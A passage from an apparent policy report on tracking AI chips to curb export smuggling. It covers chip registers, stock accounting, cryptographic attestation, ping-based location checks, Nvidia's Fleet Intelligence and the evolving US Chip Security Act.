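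*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report co-led by Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University, also calls for an international register. Chip producers and sellers would report every transfer, along with the amount of compute that each state and company controls, according to The Next Web's *AI chip tags can fight espionage from hostile states, report says* (2024).

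Convergence Analysis, a research group, examined a version that the United States could start alone. BIS would run it, and an executive order would be enough to set it up, though BIS would probably need more money from Congress.

| Proposal | What the register contains | Who reports | Who keeps it | How to check or enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Each chip's number and owner | Factories, then each holder | A group of governments | Inspections of randomly chosen chips |
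| Belfield and co-authors | Each chip's number, every transfer, and compute held by states and companies | Chip producers and sellers | An international body | Regular audits |
| Convergence Analysis | New chips and their transfers | Chip vendors, then companies that pass chips on | BIS | Possible loss of access to American suppliers |

*Tracking Compute Stocks and Flows*, a forum post that looks for precedents in firearms, cars and nuclear material, goes further and suggests that holders declare their chips in real time. Real-time declarations would help an investigator chasing a shipment, but weekly reports would probably be enough to find a warehouse that has been empty for months.

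Convergence Analysis expected registration of new chips to be easy because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market, so BIS would have to deal with only two or three companies. A register covering only those companies would now be incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. There are fewer chances to smuggle such chips when companies keep them in their own data centres and rent out access, but a government that wants to know where the world's compute is would still have to count them.

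Companies have reasons to dislike a chip register. If it leaked, it would show competitors how fast a company was expanding and could give a hostile state the addresses of the most valuable data centres. One option is to copy American gun tracing, in which some manufacturers keep their own records and officials can look up only one serial number at a time. That would protect companies' secrets, but officials could not add up one holder's chips or notice that a small trading firm had bought 10,000. As a compromise, each company could give the regulator its total and the serial numbers, but not disclose the exact building until an inspection.

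*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a proposal to put the register on a blockchain, a shared ledger in which past entries are very hard to change. This could help governments keep a shared list even if they do not trust each other. It would do nothing about an entry that was false from the start, as the Southeast Asian buyer's would have been.

### A stock account

The main use of a register is to compare what a company should have with what it does have. For one company over one year, the calculation is:

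chips unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − destroyed chips − chips counted

For example, a company might start the year with 10,000 registered chips, receive 4,000, ship 1,500 to other companies and destroy 200 that have failed. It should then have 12,300. If inspectors count 12,180, there are 120 unaccounted for. Because every chip has its own number, the inspectors know which 120 to ask about. Perhaps 70 are away for repair and 20 were recorded wrongly, which leaves 30 that the company cannot explain.

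Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since its founding in 2023, but Nvidia's survey of Megaspeed's sites found servers equivalent to only about 86,000. That leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for, or 37% of the reported imports. Some may have been in storage or on their way to a site. Without a register, outsiders cannot tell whether Megaspeed had also sold or returned some of them.

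A register would also have to count chips when they arrive, because contracts don't show how many were delivered. The Standard's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026) reports that Megaspeed had recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware, while C4ADS puts its imports from 2022 to 2025 at $4.6 billion. Nvidia is a witness in the investigation, not a target. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help* reports that Nvidia's chief executive has told lawmakers the company never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them.

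Even honest outsiders can get such an account wrong. Epoch AI's database of chip owners at one point counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, under both Oracle and "Other". This added about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the total, according to the database's changelog. The error was larger than Epoch AI's middle estimate for all the chips smuggled to China. A register with serial numbers would reveal this kind of mistake, because the same number would appear under two owners.

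#### Opening stock and the chips already sold

The first entry in the account is the hardest to fill in because millions of chips are already in use. Sellers could supply old sales records, but these would often list a distributor or a buyer who has since resold the chips. Shavit warned in 2023 that governments might be unable to locate many older chips, and that many lacked the security features his scheme needed.

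Chips sold before the register began would make up a shrinking share of the world's AI computing power as the industry grew. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continued and nobody retired any chips, the older chips' share would be about 40% after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. But their number would not fall, so anyone who had collected 20,000 unregistered H100s could still train a large model on them.

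A government could make registration a condition of repairs, software updates or resale. It would probably also need an amnesty for chips already in use, since an honest owner who bought one second-hand may have no papers for it. Pakistan gave phones a similar amnesty, letting those already in use stay on its networks.

#### Receipts and the chips that nobody recorded

An account based on reported receipts cannot detect a chip that never entered the register. These "ghost chips" could come from the factory itself. If a wafer holds 60 dies, of which 50 work, and someone at the plant records only 49 of them on each wafer, 20,000 wafers would produce 20,000 ghost chips. The recorded success rate would be 2% lower than the real one, which might look like normal variation.

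Shavit suggests watching the production lines, for instance with continuous video of the key machines. EU cigarette factories already have an independent device that records each pack's code as the machine applies it. Inspectors could also compare the number of chips with the amount of memory the packaging plant has used. TSMC itself has little to gain from stealing its customers' chips, so the greater risk is probably an employee or a smaller contractor.

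A country that stays out of the register can also make its own chips, as China does. Epoch AI's figures imply that China's domestic chips and legal imports together totalled about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. A register of American-designed chips would leave out whatever share of these came from Chinese factories. It would still help to enforce US export controls, which cover American technology, but governments could not use it to measure China's total computing power. Shavit's proposal for doing that would need every country with advanced chip factories to take part. He thinks other governments could detect a new factory by tracking sales of the specialised machines that print the chips.

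#### Shipments and resale abroad

If a seller reports shipping 1,500 chips, its buyers should report receiving chips with the same 1,500 serial numbers. If only 1,300 appear, the regulator can ask both sides about the other 200. This is a stronger check than the seller's report alone, but it fails if the buyer is a shell company that belongs to a smuggler. CNAS notes that someone can set up such a company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it.

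US law already covers the resale of restricted chips between foreign countries, but requiring foreign companies to report those sales to the US government would go further. Convergence Analysis thinks this would take a drastic expansion of the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies US export law to certain foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. BIS could then threaten to cut off American supplies, including future chips, to companies that did not report. The group expects US allies to object to the surveillance involved.

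The threat would deter a cloud company that hopes to buy next year's Nvidia chips, but it would do little to deter a trader who closes the business after one sale. Selling a smuggled chip inside China is not illegal, according to Epoch AI, so the last American-controlled entry in the register would usually be the last sale before the chip crossed the border.

Export licences can narrow the gap by making a buyer identify itself before the chips are shipped. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department will require licences for shipments of advanced chips to five countries, with an exception for some businesses headquartered in the US. A register would show whether the chips later changed hands, if the holder reported the transfer or an inspector counted the chips.

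A register of owners does not show who is using the chips, so the stock account would also balance if Chinese customers rented them and left them in Malaysia.

#### Destroyed chips

The invented company could explain its 120 missing chips by claiming that 320 chips were destroyed instead of 200. The regulator could ask for the broken chips back, or for a recycler to read each serial number before crushing them. It could also compare the company's failure rate with those of similar data centres. The company had 14,000 chips at some point in the year, so 200 failures is 1.4%, and 320 is 2.3%. The second figure would be suspicious only if the other data centres had much lower rates.

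### Proving which chip it is

The final number in the account is the count. Dummy servers can falsify it, because an inspector who reads only the serial number stickers would find every number on the list. In the Supermicro case, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen the stickers and put them on dummies before a Commerce Department inspection. Allen cites an earlier report of smugglers who copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and put the copies on other machines.

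A number on the chip itself is harder to move. Manufacturers often burn one into the silicon, where software can read it. But the number isn't secret, and someone who controls the computer can program it to report any number, as phone sellers do when they give a smuggled handset the IMEI of a registered one.

#### Keys and attestation

A secret key identifies a chip more reliably. At the factory, the manufacturer stores a different secret key in each chip and puts the matching public key in the register. In a check called attestation, an inspector sends the chip a new random number. The chip combines the number with a report on its firmware, the basic software that controls it, and signs the result with its secret key. The inspector uses the public key to check the signature. A cheat cannot reuse a recorded answer, because each inspection uses a different number.

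Nvidia's H100 already has most of the features needed for attestation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacture, a start-up process that checks the firmware's signature, and signed reports on the chip's state. A dummy server with no working chip could not produce a signed report when challenged, so attestation would have defeated the simplest form of the Supermicro deception.

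A better-prepared smuggler could put a small computer inside the dummy and connect it to the real chip in China. It would forward the inspector's random number and return the real chip's signature. The inspector would learn that the registered chip exists and works, but not whether it is in the room. The inspector could prevent this by cutting the server's outside connections during the test, if they could be sure of finding them all. Timing the reply can also show that the chip is too far away. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends combining such timing checks with a central register of where each chip is supposed to be.

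An attacker might also extract a chip's secret key and copy it into another device. Shavit assumes that a well-funded attacker with unlimited access to a chip can eventually defeat its protections, although most methods would leave visible damage. CNAS says that commercial security features need strengthening against such attackers. But if each chip has its own key, a smuggler who wants to hide 10,000 chips must extract 10,000 keys. Theft of the manufacturer's signing keys would be much worse, because the thief could approve altered firmware for every chip.

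Convergence Analysis is more sceptical and leaves hardware features out of its proposed register, because they are difficult to build and people could probably bypass them. That is a good reason not to rely on remote switches or usage limits, but a weaker objection to using keys to identify chips, since the H100 already has them and inspectors could still visit.

#### Fingerprints in the silicon

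Another method uses a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output depends on the tiny differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same design. The factory sends the circuit a set of inputs and records the outputs. An inspector can later send some of the same inputs and compare the outputs with the record. The chip does not need to store a key that someone could read out while the chip is switched off.

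The answers vary slightly with the chip's temperature and age, so the inspector has to allow for errors. For example, a chip might give 256 answers, each a 0 or a 1. It might change 13 of them between two tests, while a different chip would disagree on about 128. If the inspector accepts up to 64 differences, the right chip will pass easily, and a random other chip will have far less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing.

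*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists PUFs as a possible way to identify AI chips but says their security and feasibility need more research. Like stored keys, PUFs are vulnerable to a dummy that forwards the questions to the real chip. For now, the built-in keys are more practical.

### The comparison with nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors use almost the same stock account. A plant adds its receipts to its opening stock, subtracts what it has shipped or otherwise removed, and compares the result with the stock it measures. The difference is "material unaccounted for". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks these accounts and supports them with site visits, cameras, satellite images and samples from the surroundings.

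Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because people can count them exactly. A plant that processes 2,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 0.5% has an uncertainty of 10 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, so ordinary measurement error could hide the theft of a bomb's worth. When a count of chips comes up short, either a chip is missing or the records are wrong.

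A few missing chips also matter less than a few missing kilograms. By Shavit's figures, a training run of about 1.3 × 10^26 operations would take roughly 4,000 H100s running at full speed for a year. The invented company's 120 missing chips are 3% of that. Inspectors could therefore tolerate small gaps, but they would have to add them up across companies. If 34 companies each lost 120 chips to the same buyer, the buyer would have enough for the run.

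Old chips also lose their importance, unlike plutonium, which stays dangerous for thousands of years. A register could drop a chip model once newer ones had made it too slow to matter. But chips in storage are harder to find than plutonium because they give off no radiation for inspectors to detect. A running data centre uses a lot of electricity and produces heat, which would help inspectors find a large hidden site. Inspectors could also check a company's suspicious claim about its chips against its electricity supply. Epoch AI estimates that the Supermicro shipments contained about 80,000 chips. At roughly one kilowatt each, running them would take about 80 megawatts before cooling, and the company that supposedly owned them should have been able to show where it got the power.

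The largest difference is that most countries have agreed by treaty to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material, partly in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States is trying to keep its best chips away from China, and China has no similar reason to help count the chips that arrive. Shavit's international directory would need a similar bargain, such as access to more chips in exchange for inspections. The American register that Convergence Analysis describes could begin without one, but its inspectors could look for missing chips only in countries that let them in.

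## Checking where a chip is

A signed reply shows which chip has answered, but the chip could be anywhere with a network connection. An inspector can check whether it is at its registered location by visiting the building or by timing how long the reply takes. Researchers call the second method ping-based location verification, after the "ping" that engineers send to test a connection. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) compares it to Find My, Apple's service for locating lost phones. But the timing of a reply usually shows only the region or country a chip is in, whereas Find My can lead someone to the right street.

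### Timing the reply

The location check adds a time measurement to attestation. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a new random number, measures how long the signed reply takes to come back, and verifies the signature.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, roughly two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to go out and come back, so

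distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away, because a signal travels through fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond and has to go there and back. The chip cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre and more than 17 even by radio at the full speed of light. The chip is probably well within 200 kilometres, because it used part of the 2 milliseconds to compute the signature.

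A chip's owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive faster than this limit allows. If the owner of a chip in Singapore held the reply back until 26 milliseconds had passed, the reply would show only that the chip was within 2,600 kilometres of the server. Delay makes a chip look farther away, so it cannot help a smuggler in Shenzhen make a chip there look as if it is in Singapore.

For the same reason, timing is better at showing that a chip is in a permitted area than at showing that it has been smuggled. A server near the Chinese border might get a suspiciously quick reply from a careless smuggler's chip, but a careful smuggler would delay the reply. A regulator therefore has to ask owners to show that their chips are in a permitted area, and treat failure to do so as a reason to investigate.

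Several servers can narrow the area down. If the Singapore server gets a reply in 8 milliseconds, the chip is within 800 kilometres, which includes much of Malaysia and Sumatra. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in 1 millisecond, the chip is within 100 kilometres of that city. The two cities are about 300 kilometres apart, so the chip is in Malaysia, not Singapore. More servers also help when one has a slow connection to the data centre. Each server can repeat the test many times and keep only its fastest result, since a single quick reply is enough to set the limit.

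Like any use of attestation, the method fails if someone extracts the secret key, because they could use a copy of it to answer location checks from Singapore while the chip ran in China. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes recognising each chip by a hardware fingerprint instead. Fingerprinting re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests, but this is only a first step, because telling millions of chips apart is much harder than telling a few apart.

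The basic exchange works on existing hardware. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a small team of software engineers took a few weeks to build a prototype that located an Nvidia H100 using publicly available software. This suggests that chips already abroad could be located the same way if their owners installed the software. It would be harder to locate a chip whose owner was trying to mislead the server.

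### Slow routes and nearby borders

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. A 2024 IAPS study of the method gives the example of data sent from Moscow to New York through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. The data travelled 11,050 kilometres, though Moscow and New York are only about 7,500 kilometres apart. If the reply took the same route, the detour would add at least 35 milliseconds to the round trip, and the server could not rule out that the chip was 11,050 kilometres away.

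Detours like this can make an honest owner fail the check. A cautious regulator might use the speed of light in a vacuum, which no signal can exceed, instead of the speed in fibre. The 2-millisecond reply would then put the chip within 300 kilometres instead of 200. IAPS tested this with real network timings and thought chips would often fail to show they were near a server, perhaps more than half the time.

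Regulators could reduce these failures by having the servers time signals to each other to measure how slow normal routes are. If a round trip to a point 3,000 kilometres away usually takes 50 milliseconds in one region, the server could treat a chip that replies in 50 milliseconds as 3,000 kilometres away, although the physical limit is 5,000. This estimate is more accurate for ordinary traffic, but it doesn't guarantee a maximum distance, because someone with an unusually direct private line could make a chip look closer than it is. The physical limit is safer for deciding whether a chip could be in China, while the estimate may be good enough for choosing which site to visit.

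How close the server must be depends on the distance to the nearest forbidden territory. Seoul is about 600 kilometres from the Chinese city of Qingdao, so a server in Seoul must receive a reply within 6 milliseconds to rule Qingdao out. Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 kilometres from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so a server in Gdansk would need the reply within 1 millisecond, including signing time, which might not be possible.

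Recent methods have achieved a typical error of less than 10 kilometres using many well-placed servers. IAPS gives an error range of 10 to 1,000 kilometres for timing methods in general. It therefore distinguishes between locating any chip anywhere, which is hard, and showing that a chip is outside a restricted country, which is easier. It recommends introducing software for the easier task as soon as possible, and estimates that setting up and running such a system for several years would cost less than $1 million. That estimate covers the servers and software but presumably not the investigators who would follow up the results.

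### Satellites and internet addresses

GPS can often locate a device to within a few metres, far more precisely than timing can. But a GPS receiver calculates its position from satellite signals, which people can imitate with cheap equipment. IAPS cites a demonstration that cost about $200. In another demonstration, University of Texas researchers steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong. Metal and electrical interference in data centres also make satellite signals hard to receive. Some receivers resist false signals, but they usually need extra antennas or sensors that would be hard to fit on an AI chip.

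A chip's internet address also gives a rough idea of its location, but the chip's owner can route traffic through another country. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 Nvidia B300 chips, which generally need a licence for export to China, behind internet addresses registered there. According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026), Lava warned that the chips might be elsewhere and that the finding did not establish a violation. An address can point investigators to a suspicious company, but it is weak evidence of guilt or innocence.

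### The CSET comparison

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares five categories of method. The table divides one of them, geolocation, into its three main types.

| Method | How it works | Meets all of CSET's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits and examines the chips | Yes |
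| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chips to an examiner | No |
| Video inspection | The owner films the chips for someone elsewhere | No |
| Inventory management tools | Software keeps a list of the owner's chips | No |
| Geolocation by GPS | A receiver calculates its position from satellite signals | No |
| Geolocation by network | The verifier infers a place from the networks a chip connects to | No |
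| Geolocation by timing | Trusted servers time the chip's replies | Yes |

CSET's four criteria are that a method should be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Broadly, this means that an outsider can confirm the result, the result is precise enough to use, the owner cannot easily fake it, and the check can be repeated later. Feldgoise told Tavenner that all the rejected methods fall short on security and that some also fail on verifiability or accuracy. The researchers recommend that BIS let companies choose any method that meets all four criteria.

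Mail-in inspection does not show where an owner keeps its chips. If an examiner asks for ten chips and the owner posts them from Kuala Lumpur, the examiner learns only that the owner can obtain those ten. They may have been in China a week earlier, and the owner's thousands of other chips may still be there. Posting chips also takes them out of use and risks damaging them, so an honest company would not want to do it often.

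Video avoids the shipping, but the person holding the camera decides what to show. In a later IAPS report, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) suggests that an auditor could direct the owner around the building during the call, which would make it harder to show the same servers twice. Avellar still considers video easier to stage than a visit, partly because AI can generate false footage, but keeps it as a cheaper option between timing and a visit. CSET does not currently consider video enough to meet a requirement by itself.

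Physical inspection passed CSET's test. An inspector on site can test the chips more reliably than a remote examiner can, though dummy servers might fool a careless inspector. But an inspection shows only where the chips are that day. The Malaysian smuggler shipped 2,400 chips to China after they had passed an inspection.

#### What each method costs

CSET then compared physical inspections with timing in a simulation of more than 10 million scenarios, estimating the cost of each method and the number of diverted chips it would detect. Timing detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario.

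Timing checks can cover many more sites than visits can for the same money. Suppose smugglers have emptied ten of 300 foreign data centres. At $20,000 per visit, $1 million pays for 50 randomly chosen visits, which would find fewer than two of the emptied sites on average. IAPS estimates that the same money would pay for timing checks on all 300 for several years. Even if half of the emptied sites passed those checks, they would still expose the other five.

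The number of scenarios makes the result look more certain than it is. A simulation can try millions of combinations of costs and smuggling rates, but it cannot test an assumption they all share. No government has yet run timing checks across a large number of exported chips, so the figures for how many smugglers would evade these checks are guesses. The general ranking is still believable, because each visit needs staff and travel, while a server can repeat its check at almost no cost.

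Timing checks do not require real-time tracking, which Tech Policy Press argues is not feasible at scale because chips sit inside servers in complicated and often opaque data centres. Challenging a million chips once a day would mean about 12 challenges a second, which a network of servers could easily handle. Following up failed challenges would take much more work.

The CSET researchers say that timing has serious limitations and recommend supplementing it with physical inspections, especially to follow up suspicious results. They expect location checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but not to end smuggling. Feldgoise says it is impossible to know exactly how much smuggling those added costs would deter.

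Avellar similarly proposes timing as the first check, followed by a video call or visit if something looks wrong. BIS, the exporter or an accredited private auditor could do these checks. No accreditation system exists yet, but Avellar thinks one could help because BIS has little money and outdated technology. The administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, which Avellar says would still leave a shortfall.

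The two IAPS reports and CSET's study agree that timing is useful, but they are less independent than three separate trials would be because they consider largely the same technical idea. None reports a large test against real smugglers.

### Chips that do not answer

A chip can reply only when it has power, working software and a connection to the server. A boxed chip cannot reply, so, as Avellar notes, timing gives little information about shipping and warehousing. This matters because the servers in the Supermicro case allegedly went from the buyer to a logistics firm for repacking, without entering their intended data centre.

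A regulator could set a deadline for the first reply. A 60-day deadline would be too late to stop a burst of shipments like the one in that case, which allegedly took about three weeks, but a missed deadline could still expose the buyer before the next order. A shorter deadline would catch smugglers sooner but would also flag honest companies waiting for electricity or cooling equipment.

Other methods can track chips in transit. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, companies used to send employees to watch a production run, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate. This is expensive and relies on the employees' honesty. US authorities have used a cheaper method, hiding location trackers in some shipments. Reason reports that these were shipments thought to be at high risk of diversion, from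 makers including Dell and Super Micro. However, smugglers who repack the servers may leave the tracker behind with the original box.

Installed chips also fail to respond for reasons other than smuggling. Suppose a regulator challenges a million chips every day, and 2% don't reply because of repairs, power cuts or network faults. It would be hard to pick out 1,000 smuggled chips among those 20,000. If the regulator waits 30 days and only 0.1% of the legitimate chips are still not replying, about half of the 2,000 or so unresponsive chips will be smuggled ones, but the smugglers will have had a month before anyone investigates.

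Patterns among buyers can justify following up sooner when chips stop responding. If a thousand chips spread across 200 companies stop responding, they probably have ordinary faults, but a thousand from one new customer stopping on the same day would warrant an immediate call. For this reason, IAPS expects regulators to watch groups of chips with the same buyer or shipping company. Regulators could also look for sudden changes in response time. A chip that used to respond in 3 milliseconds and now takes 40 may have moved, or its data centre may have changed its internet provider.

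Some honest customers keep their computers off the public internet for security. They could have a trusted server installed inside the site, but then someone would have to make sure nobody moved it. Physical inspections would probably be simpler for these customers.

A smuggler can also keep chips offline. The chips in a training cluster need fast connections to each other, not to the outside world, so they could keep training without responding to the timing servers. IAPS discusses making chips shut down or run more slowly when nobody can verify their location. This would penalize smugglers for keeping chips offline, but it would also badly disrupt honest owners' work whenever a bad network route made their chips fail the check.

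### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has software that could support some of these checks. It announced the software in December 2025 as an optional way for data centres to monitor their chips, and said at the time that its chips had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. An Nvidia official said the software would estimate a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

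The service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. A customer installs a program on each server, and the program sends data to Nvidia's cloud. The program can read information but cannot change the server's settings, and Nvidia (2026) published its source code so that customers can see what it does. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the program collects, including each chip's serial number, the server's name, public internet address and last start time, and measurements such as temperature and memory use.

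The program also uses attestation to check each chip's identity and firmware, once a day or on request. An Nvidia service compares the chip's signed report with expected values and returns a pass or fail. Nvidia supports this signed check only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Older Hopper chips, such as the H100, support only the monitoring, although the H100 prototype suggests that this is not a fundamental limit of the hardware.

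The signature shows that the reply came from a genuine Nvidia chip, but locating the chip requires other data. Nvidia's technical description from May explains the signing but doesn't mention a timing test. The dashboard can group servers by site, but Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* shows that these groups start as "Unassigned" and the customer fills them in. The only other location data is the public internet address, which CSET considers too insecure to rely on. Unless the current version also times replies, a dishonest owner could label a site elsewhere "Kuala Lumpur" and route its traffic through Malaysia.

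#### From an option to a requirement

Smugglers can decline to install an optional tool, as Jacobs points out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. Nvidia began to change this in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia now had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which brings preferred access to chips.

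On November 30, Nvidia went further and said it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States. In the statement, quoted in Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*, Nvidia said the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips were still there.

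The tool covered more than 100,000 chips at the time of the announcement, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. This is fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone had reportedly imported, and about 0.5% of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips. The requirement should increase coverage, but coverage alone does not show how many diverted chips the tool would find.

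Much also depends on details that Nvidia has not published. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the company gave no start date and did not say precisely how audits would check location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that Nvidia has also not announced a penalty for refusing. Nvidia could refuse further sales to a company that does not comply, but that would do little to deter a smuggler who plans only one order.

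A smuggler may also avoid the requirement by not appearing to be a neocloud. The buyer in the Supermicro case, for example, allegedly ordered servers as if for its own use. Even a neocloud with 10,000 chips could install the program on only 8,000 and sell the rest. Nvidia would notice only if it compared the enrolled serial numbers with a complete record of deliveries, including those made through server makers and resellers. A register of chips would provide that record.

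The cost to honest companies seems low because the tool is free. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, spoke to Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with customers in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried that the wider US rules would slow business with properly vetted customers, but he was willing to commit to using Fleet Intelligence if that helped them get approval for chips.

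### Who else could use the data

A timing check shows only that a particular chip is switched on and within some distance of the server, not what model it is running or who has rented it. IAPS describes the method as a way for owners to make claims that others can verify, not a means of spying on them. Repeated checks would still show roughly when a company opened a new site or moved its chips. A regulator could limit this by keeping only the result, such as "outside China", and deleting the exact times.

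Fleet Intelligence collects far more. If the data leaked, competitors could learn how many chips a company had and how busy they were. Lava's discovery in October came from such a leak. Customers had left a different Nvidia monitoring tool, which did not ask for a password, open to the internet. Lava could see more than 12,000 chips at nearly 300 organisations, according to The Vanguard USA. It could also see that nearly 60% of the chips were idle at that moment.

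Foreign governments worry instead about backdoors. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained any, and Nvidia denied that they did. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked* points out that almost any hardware that communicates with an outside server could reveal its rough location through the timing of its replies. A timing check therefore needs no hidden access to the chip, but the customer still has to trust the software that sends the reply. Publishing the source code helps if the customer can confirm that the installed software matches it.

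Buyers may dislike location checks even if the software is safe. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Marketplace (2025) that many would be uncomfortable with the surveillance, and rightly so. He also warned that making American AI harder to obtain gives China more reason to invest in its own. That incentive comes mostly from the export controls and would exist without location checks. The discomfort could matter more in countries such as Malaysia, where customers can buy American chips legally but may not want an American company to hold a list of what they own.

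## The US Chip Security Act and the chip industry

Nvidia can drop its Fleet Intelligence requirement at any time, but the Chip Security Act would legally require some kind of check on American AI chips sold abroad. Eight members of Congress from both parties introduced the bill in the House in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Its lead sponsor is Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican. Since then, the bill has become less strict and much more likely to pass.

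### What the bill requires

On June 28, 2026, Huizenga offered a detailed version as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) covers chips powerful enough to fall under US export controls, and computers that contain them, if companies design or market them for data centres. It leaves out gaming cards, ordinary central processors and network switches.

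The amendment would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce names.

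A mechanism can be an inspection or stock count at the approved site, or a timing check by a trusted server. It can also be a company's regular certification that all its chips are accounted for. The company must have its headquarters in the United States, belong to a company that does, or be one that Commerce considers reliable. Commerce can accept other methods if they show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

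The rules can vary by region and by company. For example, Microsoft might certify the chips in its own Irish data centres, while a new cloud company in Malaysia might have to accept timing checks and visits. This would save money where the risk is low, but a certification is only a statement from the company that controls the chips. Of the methods CSET compared, only physical inspection and timing met all its criteria.

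The amendment would also allow Commerce to keep a register of exported chips, recording each chip's location and current user, and to require anyone from the designer to the distributor to supply the information. It does not oblige Commerce to use these powers.

The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States, and chips already abroad would need a location-verification mechanism only if they were reexported or transferred. A smuggler who bought servers in California and shipped them abroad without a licence would also ignore the requirement to add the mechanism. Unless Commerce had a record of the domestic sale, it might not know that those servers should be subject to location checks.

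#### The timetable

Commerce would first study the possible mechanisms and report to Congress within 210 days. It would have to propose a rule within 270 days and finish it within a year. If the president signed the bill on December 31, 2026, the report would be due in late July 2027, the proposed rule in late September and the final rule at the end of the year. The requirement would have to be consistent with the report's recommendations, so Commerce would have a lot of control over how strict it is.

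Commerce would then study stronger mechanisms, with the first study due two years after the bill became law and annual updates for three more years. Each would have to cover the effect on a chip's performance, the risk of new security flaws and the cost of defeating the mechanism at scale. Commerce would have up to two years after a study to require stronger mechanisms. Assuming the same signing date, a mechanism from the first study might not become mandatory until the end of 2030.

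#### Kill switches and waivers

A kill switch would let someone turn a chip off remotely, and geofencing would stop it from working outside a permitted area. The amendment bars reading the law as directing Commerce to require either one, or to require physical changes to a chip for location checks. It does not ban Commerce from requiring them, and the same clause leaves the department's other export powers intact.

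Commerce could waive any of the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if its existing powers could not deal with competition from foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice of the waiver and a quantitative justification for it. Breaking the rules would count as a violation of the 2018 export control law, with the same fines and prison terms.

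### How the text changed

The US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), the version introduced in May of that year, was shorter and stricter.

| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What each exported chip needs | Location verification | An approved way to check for illegal diversion |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Reports of diversion | Licence holders must report credible information | Commerce may require a report when a check fails |
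| Stronger mechanisms | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Who supplies data for the record | Licence holders | Anyone from designer to distributor |

The original bill also required Commerce to study ways of verifying what a chip was computing and of changing how smuggled chips work. The second study could have led to a kill switch. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) dropped both studies. It also doubled the deadline to a year, listed inspections and company certifications as alternatives to timing, and added the clause on kill switches.

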